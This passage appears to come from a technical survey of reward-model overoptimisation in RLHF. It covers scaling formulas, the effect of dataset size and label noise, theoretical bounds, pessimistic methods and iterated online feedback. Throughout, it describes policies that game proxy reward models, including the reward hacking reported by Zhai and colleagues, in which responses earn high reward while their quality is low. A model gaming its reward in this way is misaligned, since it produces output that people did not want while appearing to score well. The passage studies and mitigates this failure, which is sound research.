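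Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proxy has α = 0.6 and β = 0.10. Gold reward then peaks at 0.90, at d = 3 (9 nats). If more training data lowers β to 0.08 and leaves α unchanged, the peak rises to about 1.13 and moves to d = 3.75 (14 nats). If more data instead raises α by 20% and leaves β at 0.10, the peak is 1.30, at 13 nats. Improvements in α raise the peak more because its height depends on the square of α.

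With best-of-n, most of the extra optimisation that a later peak allows is impractical, because a divergence of 9 nats requires about 22,000 responses per prompt and 14 nats requires about 3.5 million. A developer who stops at n = 1,000, before either peak, would still get a useful gain when β falls from 0.10 to 0.08, as the gold reward would rise from 0.87 to 0.99.

The later peak matters more in reinforcement learning. The slope of the second formula is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is βd. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.20, the peak is at 55 nats. Lowering β by a fifth, to 0.16, moves it to about 245 nats and raises the gold reward there from 1.5 to 2.5. Because the peak's position depends exponentially on α/β, a small error in the fitted β also moves the predicted peak a long way.

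Gao and colleagues tentatively connect the two parameters to the two explanations of overoptimisation given in the first section. They attribute a shortfall in α, compared with the rate at which the proxy reward rises, to ordinary noise in the scores, and β mostly to unfamiliar outputs. If they are right, more comparisons from the same source should improve α more reliably than β, but the data are not clean enough to show whether this happens.

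### What changed with the amount of data

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons with one small proxy, the one with 12 million parameters. For best-of-n they trained every combination of proxy size and dataset size. In the main data experiments the policy stayed at 1.2 billion parameters, and there was no KL penalty. (The choice of policy may not matter much. When they optimised a 6-billion-parameter policy against the 12-million-parameter proxy, gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, although the larger policy had less to gain.)

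With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies' validation loss stayed close to the chance level of 0.693, and optimising against them brought little or no gold reward. Larger proxies did not need substantially fewer comparisons than small ones to pass this threshold. This is surprising, since a larger pre-trained model usually needs fewer examples to learn a task. The researchers note that the result contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be an artefact of this set-up.

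Above the threshold, every proxy reward model improved with more data, and larger models generally improved faster. More comparisons also led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n sampling. But overoptimisation did not disappear at any dataset size tested, and the largest dataset had only 90,000 comparisons.

They could not say how much resistance each doubling of the data adds. When they varied the proxy's size, α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and in reinforcement learning a single α worked for all sizes. This let them predict the peak for a given proxy. When they varied the amount of data, α and β followed no such pattern. An explicit law for data and divergence together came only in 2026, when Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

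The untidiness may be partly because the smallest datasets produce nearly flat curves. If a proxy has learned almost nothing, gold reward neither rises nor falls much, and both α and β are close to zero. Their ratio, which determines where the peak is, then depends mostly on noise. The peak is only a useful measure once the proxy has learned enough to improve the policy.

### New comparisons and repeated ones

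If a reward model is trained on each comparison once, a larger dataset also means more updates to its weights. The threshold at 2,000 might then reflect a minimum amount of training rather than of information. Gao and colleagues tested this by training some proxies on 2,000 comparisons four times and others on 8,000 comparisons once, so that both groups processed the same number of examples. They chose these sizes because the sharp improvement occurs between them.

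| Training data | Validation loss | Rough equivalent in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.6861 | 56% |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.6839 | 57% |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.6549 | 64% |

The last column is calculated from the loss, not measured. It gives the accuracy that a well-calibrated reward model with that loss would have if it were equally confident about every comparison.

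Repeating the same comparisons lowered the loss by 0.002, while adding new ones lowered it by 0.031. The difference was even clearer after optimisation. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the gold reward unchanged, while one pass over 8,000 improved it substantially. The number of different comparisons evidently mattered more than the number of passes, at least near the threshold.

It is unclear how far this result extends. The test covers four passes over one small, noise-free dataset, so it doesn't show whether a second pass over 90,000 comparisons would help. Some developers do repeat their data, but the result suggests that repeated examples shouldn't be counted as if they were newly collected.

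### The same experiment with noisy labels

Human labels are much noisier than those of a gold model, so the benefit of more data might be quite different in practice. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the data experiment with openly available models and deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. The full dataset had 46,000 prompts with one pair of responses each, so adding comparisons also added prompts, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

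"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" varied the amount of data while keeping the proxy at 44 million parameters and the share of wrong labels at 25%, and trained every proxy for five passes over its data. It then optimised against the proxies using either best-of-12,500 sampling or 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. As in Gao and colleagues' results, larger datasets gave better gold rewards, but overoptimisation still occurred when the policy moved far enough from its starting point. Combining several reward models improved results further. This is good evidence that the original finding does not depend on OpenAI's models or on perfect labels.

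Wrong labels make a dataset equivalent to a smaller clean one. Suppose that without noise the better response would win a certain kind of comparison 60% of the time, a lead of 10 points over an even split. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random reduces the lead to 5 points. The random variation in the labels stays about the same, so detecting the smaller lead takes about four times as many comparisons. On this rough calculation, 46,000 comparisons with 25% wrong labels are worth about 11,500 clean ones. The loss is larger for clear-cut comparisons, because their clean labels would hardly vary.

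Coste and colleagues found overoptimisation hard to observe with clean labels, because compute limited them to n = 12,500, a divergence of 8.4 nats. (Generating and scoring that many responses to 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 processors.) With noisy labels, they could see it within the same range. Noise apparently moves the decline to smaller divergences, much as a smaller dataset would.

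However, random flips are an optimistic model of human error. They are equally likely on easy and hard comparisons, while people disagree mostly about close cases. They also favour no particular kind of response, so a large enough dataset averages them out, but it would not average out a preference that labellers share. Neither experiment includes shared errors, except any that the gold models learned from people, which the experiments treat as correct.

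The source of the comparisons also stayed fixed in both experiments. All of the responses came from the policy before optimisation, so even the largest datasets contain few examples of what it writes afterwards. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that because the policy's responses shift in this way, standard training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. More data could still bring steady gains, even if training never reaches that policy.

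### Whether validation loss predicts robustness

A small reward model trained on many comparisons can reach the same validation loss as a large one trained on fewer. Gao and colleagues hypothesised that two such models would be equally robust to optimisation. If this were true, developers could predict robustness from validation loss, without optimising any policy, and could improve robustness by adding data or parameters, whichever cost less.

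They checked this by plotting gold reward at n = 1,000 against validation loss for their combinations of reward-model size and dataset size, and describe the result as weak evidence in favour. The evidence is also weak because the divergence at n = 1,000 is only 5.9 nats, well before the peak in the invented example above. The plot mainly shows how much a proxy improves the policy under moderate optimisation, and may show little about when gold reward starts to decline.

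Validation loss seems to be a poor guide to robustness among similar reward models. Coste and colleagues trained five 44-million-parameter proxies on identical clean data, changing only the random seed, which affects the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. Their validation losses differed slightly. The proxy with the highest loss did not overoptimise under best-of-n, while some with lower losses did. A trend could still hold across larger differences in loss, but some of the variation in robustness comes from randomness in training that validation loss doesn't reflect.

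Large differences in accuracy can also mislead. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used language models to judge which of two short stories was better. Some judges gave their verdict immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold model on a fixed set of human-written stories. But policies trained on the immediate judges' verdicts reached better peak performance in seven of eight matched settings. Some reasoning judges also produced better policies when taken from partway through their own training, before their accuracy peaked.

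The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, because the two kinds of judge differ in training method as well as in whether they reason. The gold model also gives immediate verdicts, which might favour judges that do the same, and a limited check with a different gold model was inconclusive. The result doesn't concern dataset size directly, but it weakens the inference from "more data raises accuracy" to "more data makes the reward model safer to optimise". Support for that inference has to come from experiments that carry out the optimisation.

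### An apparent counterexample

One experiment seems to directly contradict the claim that more data helps. In *Online Self-Preferring Language Models*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback with their own method, in which a language model judges its own responses. As part of this, they trained reward models on different shares of two datasets of human comparisons, one of helpful dialogues from Anthropic and one of Reddit summaries from OpenAI. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on test comparisons.

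| Share of the data | Helpful dialogues | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 44% |
| 2% | 53% | 57% |
| 10% | 56% | 60% |
| 50% | 62% | 65% |
| All | 62% | 70% |

So far the results are unsurprising. Two per cent of the dialogue data is 1,525 comparisons, which is below the threshold that Gao and colleagues found, and the reward model is indeed close to chance. Two per cent of the summaries is 1,850 comparisons, also below the threshold, yet accuracy there is already 57%. The threshold is probably not a universal number. (The main text of the paper attributes the figure of 53% to summaries, but the accuracy table and the appendix both assign it to the dialogues.)

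Zhai and colleagues also used the dialogue reward models to train policies on prompts from two question forums, one about baking and one about academic life. They estimated true quality with a separate reward model trained on both the dialogues and forum data. The reward model trained on all the dialogues led to serious reward hacking, with the policy producing low-quality responses that earned high training rewards. Surprisingly, there was less reward hacking with the reward model trained on only 2% of the dialogues, and the policy did better.

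Their tentative explanation is that the weaker reward model could not optimise the policy effectively. In the best-of-n formula, suppose a weaker proxy has α = 0.06 and β = 0.01, a tenth of the values in the earlier example. Gold reward still peaks at 9 nats, but at 0.09 instead of 0.90. Continuing to 16 nats would lower gold reward by 0.10 with the stronger proxy but only 0.01 with the weaker one, because both the gains and the losses from optimising against the weaker proxy are a tenth as large.

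The KL penalty would strengthen the effect in reinforcement learning. With a penalty coefficient c, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of choosing one response over another by e^(Δ/c), where Δ is the difference between their scores. Zhai and colleagues used c = 0.05. A well-calibrated reward model with 53% accuracy would typically score its preferred response only 0.12 points above the other, and one with 62% accuracy would score it 0.49 points above. The first difference multiplies the odds by about 11, and the second by about 18,000. Real training stops far short of this optimum, and the scores need not be well calibrated, but the same penalty still restrains the policy much more when the reward model is less accurate.

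Results on the original tasks also fit the explanation. On summaries, the policy trained with the full reward model scored 2.78, compared with 1.82 for the one trained with 2% of the data. On dialogues, the scores were 0.932 and 0.924, and a policy with no preference training scored 0.919, so training with either reward model improved the policy only slightly.

Weak steering by the reward model may not fully explain the result. In the 2% runs on the original tasks, the researchers also fine-tuned the starting policy on only 2% of the preferred responses. If they did the same for the forum prompts, the runs differ in their starting policies as well as their reward models. They also report an advantage for 2% of the data across the methods they tested, including their own, which did not overoptimise on these prompts. Without overoptimisation, a reward model that only steered less should have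 produced a smaller improvement, so something else about the smaller dataset probably helped.

The change of prompts also matters. Gao and colleagues drew the prompts for reward modelling and for optimisation from the same broad range of instructions. In the forum experiment, the reward model learned more about dialogues from the other 98% of the data, but presumably little about baking. The reward model could have become more confident in its scores without becoming much more accurate on the questions the policy had to answer. The experiment is better evidence about distribution shift than about dataset size, and it doesn't show that a smaller dataset makes a reward model more robust.

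A fair test would compare the policies at equal KL divergence and report each one's peak as well as its final score. Raychev and colleagues provide something close to this. They used two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges, one with no training on story comparisons (60% accuracy) and one trained on roughly 20,000 of them (83% accuracy). They rated the resulting policies by head-to-head comparisons, so a higher gold rating means more wins. The policy trained by the second judge reached 803 during the run, higher than the first policy ever did, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, while the first policy was at 542. The final ratings alone would suggest that the training data did harm, but a developer who stopped the second policy near 803 would have had much the better of the two.

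## How far a policy can be optimised for a given number of comparisons

Developers can't use Gao and colleagues' formulas to predict how much optimisation a particular dataset will support, because the fitted numbers followed no pattern as the dataset grew. Aouad and colleagues studied how much any policy could gain from M comparisons if it used them perfectly and moved at most K nats from its starting point. They found that the gain grows at most like the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller.

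### A model in which every response is separate

The model has a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is admissible for a given prompt with probability p. The training data are labels for M pairs of responses, and whoever picks the pairs doesn't know the rewards or which prompt will come later.

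The starting policy chooses among the admissible responses without knowing anything about their rewards, so its average reward is μ. The optimised policy sees all the labels before it chooses. Its gain Δ is its average gold reward minus μ, and Aouad and colleagues prove that

Δ ≤ σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The ceiling applies to every training method that fits the assumptions behind the formula, because the formula includes no reward model and lets the policy use the labels in any way. The share p represents how much the responses that suit different prompts overlap. Aouad and colleagues treat it as a stylised measure of how much comparisons made for one prompt help with another.

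### Why the gain cannot exceed the ceiling

The limit from K rests on a standard inequality. For any quantity f and any two distributions P and Q,

average of f under P ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + log(average of e^f under Q).

Let P describe the optimised policy's choices and Q the starting policy's choices, and let f be t(R − μ), where R is the gold reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. The left side is then tΔ. The starting policy chooses without regard to reward, so under Q the reward is an ordinary normal draw, for which the last term equals t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

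Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t, so we can choose t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the right side smallest. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), and their sum is σ√(2K).

M compared pairs contain at most 2M different responses. The labels carry no information about any others, so choosing an uncompared response gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than someone who knew the exact reward of every compared response and chose the best admissible one, or an uncompared one if all of those were below average.

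Let Z be this chooser's gain. It is either zero or the largest value of R − μ among the admissible compared responses, of which there are on average at most 2pM. The value e^(tZ) is one of the terms 1, e^(t(R₁ − μ)), e^(t(R₂ − μ)) and so on, so it cannot exceed their sum. Taking averages gives

average of e^(tZ) ≤ 1 + 2pM·e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2).

Because the exponential function curves upwards, e raised to the average of tZ is no larger than the average of e^(tZ). Taking logarithms and dividing by t leaves

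Δ ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same step gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The upper bound is the same for noisy labels because the derivation doesn't depend on label accuracy.

### Setting the KL budget by the number of comparisons

The two limits are equal when K = log(1 + 2pM), so the budget K should grow roughly as log(pM). With a smaller budget, the policy can't use all the information in the labels, and a larger budget doesn't raise the limit set by the labels.

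Suppose p = 0.01. With 10,000 comparisons, 1 + 2pM is 201. Its logarithm is 5.30, which gives a ceiling of 3.26σ. With 1,000,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 9.90 and the ceiling is 4.45σ. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by just over a third and the usable budget by about 4.6 nats. For best-of-n, 5.3 nats corresponds to about 550 responses per prompt and 9.9 nats to about 54,000, so the usable n grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. A developer who stops at 4 nats has a ceiling of 2.83σ with either dataset, although the larger one should still bring a real reward model closer to that ceiling.

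It is less clear that a policy can get near the ceiling. To show that the growth rate is right, Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset by taking about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair, which reveals their complete ranking. The policy draws a random group of up to e^K admissible responses from the ranking and returns the best. For large budgets and datasets, its gain is about

σ √(2 min(K, log(p√(2M)))).

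Taking the square root of M halves its logarithm, so this is eventually within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. With noisy labels, the policy can rank responses by the share of comparisons they won, and the resulting shortfall goes to zero as the dataset grows.

The gap is wider with realistic numbers of comparisons. With p = 0.01, the proof requires at least 80,000 comparisons. A million comparisons are enough to rank 1,414 responses, of which about 14 would be admissible for any one prompt. The best of 14 normal draws is on average 1.7σ above the mean, well below 4.45σ. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how the gain grows than for predicting its size.

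The theory also explains a plateau in gold reward but not a decline. The proxy in the proof scores each response at its expected gold reward given the labels, so average proxy reward equals average gold reward for every policy, and optimising the proxy further can't lower average gold reward. Aouad and colleagues warn that a budget growing faster than log(pM) risks overoptimisation. That seems right in practice, but the risk depends on the reward model overrating some responses, which the proxy in their proof doesn't do.

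### Peak reward from 600 to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter policy. They then split each prompt's responses into 300 pairs, which made 300,000 comparisons in total. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these, in a single pass.

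To evaluate the proxies, they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They applied best-of-n with many values of n up to 8,192 (a KL divergence of about 8 nats) and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached. They also tried exponential tilting, which multiplies the probability of each sampled response by e^(βr), where r is its proxy reward and β sets the strength of optimisation. The result approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

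The researchers trained some proxies on noisy labels, drawing each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability implied by the two gold scores. Of these labels, 33.6% differed from the exact ones. Unlike the random flips that Coste and colleagues used, these errors occur mostly in pairs with similar gold scores.

The researchers then fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M) to the peak gold rewards. The table gives R², the share of variation each curve explains, for four of their ten settings.

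| Proxy, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, exact, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Peak gold reward rises roughly with the logarithm of the dataset size, M, as held-out accuracy did for Stiennon and colleagues. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The pattern holds for both methods and all three proxy sizes.

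### How much of the law the experiment tests

The evidence for √log M over log M is much weaker. If the two curves are matched at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the largest gap between them is about 4% of the total rise over that range. For the smallest proxy, the researchers' significance tests did not distinguish them in any setting, and log M fits slightly better with noisy labels. The tests do favour √log M for the two larger proxies with exact labels. The choice matters only moderately for planning. Under √log M, going from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons would add 59% of the rise seen in the experiment, compared with 74% under log M.

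In this experiment, the numbers of prompts and training updates grew along with the number of comparisons, M. Each prompt came with 300 comparisons and each update used 600, so increasing M from 600 to 300,000 also increased the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000 and the number of updates from 1 to 500. After a single update from a randomly initialised scoring layer, a proxy is barely trained. Gao and colleagues' test with repeated comparisons suggests that extra updates alone do little, but they ran it on a different range of sizes. The effect of prompt variety is still unknown, and 300,000 comparisons spread over 10,000 prompts might well have done better than the same number spread over 1,000.

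Aouad and colleagues report fits only for the height of the peak, not its position, so the advice to increase K like log(pM) rests on the theory. They found each peak using gold rewards, which a developer doesn't have. Since a and b are both free parameters, the fits test the shape of the curve but not the predicted size of the gain.

More fundamentally, the theory's mechanism can't have produced these results. In the theory, nothing can be learned about responses that were never compared, but the evaluation used only such responses. Also, if all that is known about a response is that it won one comparison, its expected reward is 0.56σ above the mean, and no number of separate pairs can raise the gain above that. Yet the measured gains kept growing with M. The proxies must have learned features of good responses that carry over to new ones, which the theory represents only through p. The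 experiment therefore supports the formula as a description but provides little evidence about why it holds.

Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and policy training to future work. Human labels may be harder for a language model to learn than those of the gold model, which is itself a language model. Reinforcement learning might also find a bad response that the starting policy would produce once in ten million attempts, which best-of-n and tilting can't do because they select from 8,192 of that policy's samples.

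### When the best-fitting reward misleads

A theory of why gold reward falls has to allow the reward model to be wrong about responses for which it has little data. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) studies such errors under the opposite assumption about generalisation. In its model, the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, so each comparison is informative about every response that shares those features. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove that the error in the fitted weights shrinks roughly like √(d/n), where n here is the number of comparisons.

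However, this result measures the error only along the feature differences that occur in the data. A weight can therefore stay badly wrong if few comparisons give information about it, even when the overall fit looks excellent. Zhu and colleagues show the consequence in an example with four responses and true weights of −1, 0.1 and 0.9.

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
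| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

All but one of the comparisons are between A and B, which differ only in the second feature, so the data determine the second feature's weight well. The remaining comparison is between B and C, which differ only in the first feature. C is better by one point, but under the Bradley–Terry model B wins 27% of the time. When B wins, the best-fitting weight for the first feature is positive, so A appears better than D. A policy that maximises the fitted reward then picks A or B and loses at least one point compared with D. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons above one.

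More data doesn't help here because every additional comparison is between A and B. If even 1% of the comparisons were between B and C, the error would disappear as the dataset grew. The claim that the best fit fails at any dataset size therefore depends on an extreme allocation of comparisons. Real datasets also have uneven coverage, but it is less extreme.

Their remedy is pessimism, which means scoring each response at the low end of what the data allow. The pessimistic score of a response is

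fitted score − margin,

where the margin is large if the data say little about the response's features. In the example, the margin for D shrinks like 1/√n. The margins for A and B don't shrink, because both depend on the first weight. The policy therefore learns to avoid A and B, and its loss falls towards zero as comparisons accumulate.

More generally, the pessimistic policy's loss is at most about Λ√(d/n), where Λ is larger when the comparisons cover the best policy's responses poorly. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Halving the loss takes four times as many comparisons, as does keeping the loss the same when Λ doubles. The data need to cover only the responses of the policy we hope to match, because the margin keeps the pessimistic policy away from bad responses that are poorly covered.

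A hundredfold increase in comparisons cuts Zhu and colleagues' bound on the loss to a tenth, while under the logarithmic law it raised the ceiling by about a third in the earlier example. The difference comes mostly from what each theory assumes can be learned. If the reward depends on d shared weights, there are only d numbers to learn and the policy approaches the best possible one, but if each response has to be learned separately, there is always a better response that nobody has compared yet. Real reward models are presumably somewhere in between. For rewards that aren't linear in fixed features, Zhu and colleagues' error bound contains a term that doesn't vanish with more data, and their exact method isn't practical for a neural network.

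*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) extends this kind of guarantee to general reward models. The loss again falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The method chooses the policy that does best against an adversary, who picks a reward model that fits the comparisons well but gives the policy a low score. In practice, this means adding an imitation term that trains the policy to reproduce well-covered responses, such as the preferred ones.

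In their example, three responses are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only comparison is one in which the first beat the second. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, drives the probability of the second response to zero. But the comparison doesn't constrain how the policy divides the remaining probability between the first and third responses, so it may give half to the third. The imitation term moves all the probability to the first.

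### Coverage and the number of draws

For best-of-n, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how coverage limits the useful number of draws. They start from a reward model whose mean squared error is ε² on the starting policy's responses. They measure coverage by the coefficient

C = the average, over responses y drawn from the target policy, of π*(y) / π₀(y),

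where π* is the target policy and π₀ the starting one. If the target picks evenly from the best 1% of the starting policy's responses, C is 100. They prove that any method must, in some cases, lose at least a quarter of √(C·ε²) compared with the target.

Best-of-n does worse than this. With rewards between 0 and 1, and apart from constant factors, its loss is at most

C·log(1/ε)/n + √(n·ε²).

The first term falls as n grows, because more draws make it more likely that one of them is as good as the target's response. The second term is the loss from relying on an imperfect reward model. It follows from the density n·u^(n−1) given in the first section, which never exceeds n. Best-of-n therefore makes no response more than n times as probable as before, so the mean squared error on the selected responses is at most n·ε². With ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.1 at n = 100 and reaches 1, the whole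 range of the reward, at n = 10,000. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss does grow this way.

They take the reward model as given, but its error can be roughly linked to dataset size. If all the error comes from sampling, ε² falls in proportion to 1/M, so the number of draws, n, can grow in proportion to M without increasing the second term. This matches the rule from Aouad and colleagues' formula. Minimising the whole bound gives a more cautious rule, in which the best n grows only as the cube root of M, ignoring logarithms. A hundred times as many comparisons would then justify about 4.6 times as many draws, which adds 1.5 nats, compared with 4.6 nats under the proportional rule. The bound is cautious because it allows for errors on the responses where they do the most damage.

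Under both rules, the usable divergence grows with the logarithm of M, but the rates differ by a factor of three. Neither rule helps if the labels share a bias, because ε² then stops falling at some point as M grows, and the usable n stops rising.

Huang and colleagues' own method applies pessimism at the time of sampling. It multiplies the starting probability of each response by

max(0, (score − λ)/β),

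where β sets the degree of caution and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. A program estimates λ from a batch of draws, then goes through the draws and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. With a well-chosen β, the loss is of order √(C·ε²), which matches the lower limit for any method, and the guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows.

The weights rise linearly with the score, which limits the damage from overrated responses. With β = 0.1 and scores between 0 and 1, no response can become more than 11 times as probable as before. The corresponding policy under a KL penalty has weights e^(score/β), so a response scoring 1 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one scoring 0.

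In experiments with 8,192 draws per question, the pessimistic method helped most when the reward model was poor. On grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-n with the smallest of four reward models lowered a policy's accuracy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method left it roughly unchanged (+0.9% ± 0.9). With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences on other tasks were within the margin of error. The comparison somewhat favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers chose the best β for each case but kept n at 8,192, and a smaller n would have avoided some of best-of-n's losses.

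### Why a budget in nats is not enough

Zhu and colleagues see the usual KL penalty as a practical form of pessimism, because it keeps the policy close to responses that the data cover. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting, and recommend a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which equals (C − 1)/2. The two positions are compatible, because a penalty can reduce overfitting without being strong enough to prevent it.

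Two policies can have almost the same KL divergence from the original policy but very different values of C. Suppose that one policy produces only the best 35% of the original responses, in their original proportions. Its divergence is about 1.05 nats, and C is 2.9. Another policy produces one flawed response 10% of the time, although that response originally had a probability of one in a million. Its divergence is about 1.06 nats, because the divergence depends on the logarithm of the 100,000-fold increase, but C is about 10,000.

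If the loss is of order √(C·ε²) and ε² falls like 1/M, the number of comparisons M needed to keep the loss below a given level is proportional to C. The second policy would therefore need roughly 3,500 times as many comparisons as the first, although their KL divergences are almost the same. Setting the KL limit K from M is reasonable for best-of-n, because n caps how much more probable any response can become. Reinforcement learning has no such cap, so the same KL divergence could be harmless or far beyond what the data support.

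## Whether fresh judgements of the policy's own outputs do more than a larger fixed set

If reinforcement learning can lead a policy to produce outputs that the reward model's training comparisons don't cover, developers can collect new comparisons of the policy's current outputs. This is slower than reusing an old dataset, because training has to wait for the labels. Whether it is worth the delay depends on how much more a fresh comparison improves the reward model than another old one would.

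### How a large old dataset can mislead

To put invented numbers on Gao and colleagues' example of answer length, suppose the true quality of an answer x hundred words long is 4x − x², which peaks at 200 words, and the reward model can only learn a straight line. The starting policy writes answers of around 100 words, where quality rises by about two points per extra hundred words, so the reward model learns that slope. Training then lengthens the answers to around 300 words, where quality falls by about two points per extra hundred words. A million more comparisons of 100-word answers would only make the reward model's estimate of the wrong slope more precise. A hundred comparisons of 275-word answers with 325-word ones would probably correct it, because people would prefer the shorter answer 73% of the time.

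In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama doubt for the same reason that unlimited data would be enough. As the dataset grows, the reward model gets closer to the best fit to the starting policy's responses, which is usually not the best fit to the current policy's. The argument assumes that the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly. A model that could learn the whole curve would eventually get 300-word answers right too, but it would need a great many comparisons to detect the slight curvature among 100-word answers.

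*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) shows how quickly a reward model can go out of date. It describes how developers of a social chat product built 15 successive versions of a chat model on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They collected comparisons in batches and retrained the reward model on everything gathered so far. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on one of their two kinds of chat data from late 2024.

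| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Adding a batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch by 12 to 17 points, while the three later batches together raised accuracy on the September batch by only 1.7 points. Accuracy on a particular batch therefore depended far more on having comparisons from that batch than on the total number of comparisons. The product and its users' conversations changed between batches along with the policy, so the drop in accuracy on each new batch probably overstates the effect of changes in the policy.

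Adding labels also helps little if they mostly cover bad responses. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues report that early policies gave the same exaggerated answers to sensitive questions, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. To collect the harmlessness data, they had asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful of two responses and continue the conversation from it. The comparisons therefore contained many bad responses and few good, sophisticated ones. The policy's harmlessness scores soon reached the upper tail of the scores in the data. More comparisons collected the same way would have added little in that range, so Bai and colleagues planned to ask crowdworkers for the best response instead.

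### The collection loop

Iterated training, also known as online RLHF, keeps the comparisons close to the policy by repeating five steps:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the current policy.
2. Have people, or a gold model in an experiment, label the better response in each pair.
3. Combine the new comparisons with all, some or none of the earlier ones.
4. Retrain the reward model on the result.
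5. Optimise the policy against the new reward model, then return to the first step.

*RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide for open-source developers, adds each round's comparisons to those from earlier rounds. AgentPRM uses the same loop to train process reward models for agents.

The idea is older than chatbots. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers at OpenAI retrained the reward model 19 times during two million episodes of reinforcement learning. If they had N₀ labels at the start and wanted N by the end, the number they required after a fraction t of training was

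N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − t)²).

Three quarters of the new labels arrived in the first half of training, and training paused if the labellers fell behind. Collecting labels during training was important for summarisation but not for simpler tasks that changed the style of a text. Perhaps the starting policy already produced enough examples of the desired style for a fixed dataset to cover it.

### A formula for k rounds

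Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate what the loop gains. They divide a total distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, into k rounds. Each round covers a distance of d/k and starts with a newly trained reward model, so it adds a gold reward of

(d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)).

Adding up k such rounds gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The first two terms are the gold reward from a single reward model, so retraining adds βd log k. With invented values of β = 0.1, d = 10 and k = 4, the gain is 0.1 × 10 × 1.39, or about 1.4. If α is 0.6, gold reward rises from 3.7 with one reward model to 5.1 with four.

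Retraining leaves the α term unchanged because it is proportional to distance. Four rounds of length d/4 contribute 4 × α × d/4 = αd, the same as one round of length d. This fits Gao and colleagues' interpretation of α as ordinary noise, since a new reward model trained on as many comparisons as the last is presumably about as noisy. The β term, which they link to unfamiliar outputs, shrinks because each round restarts the distance from zero.

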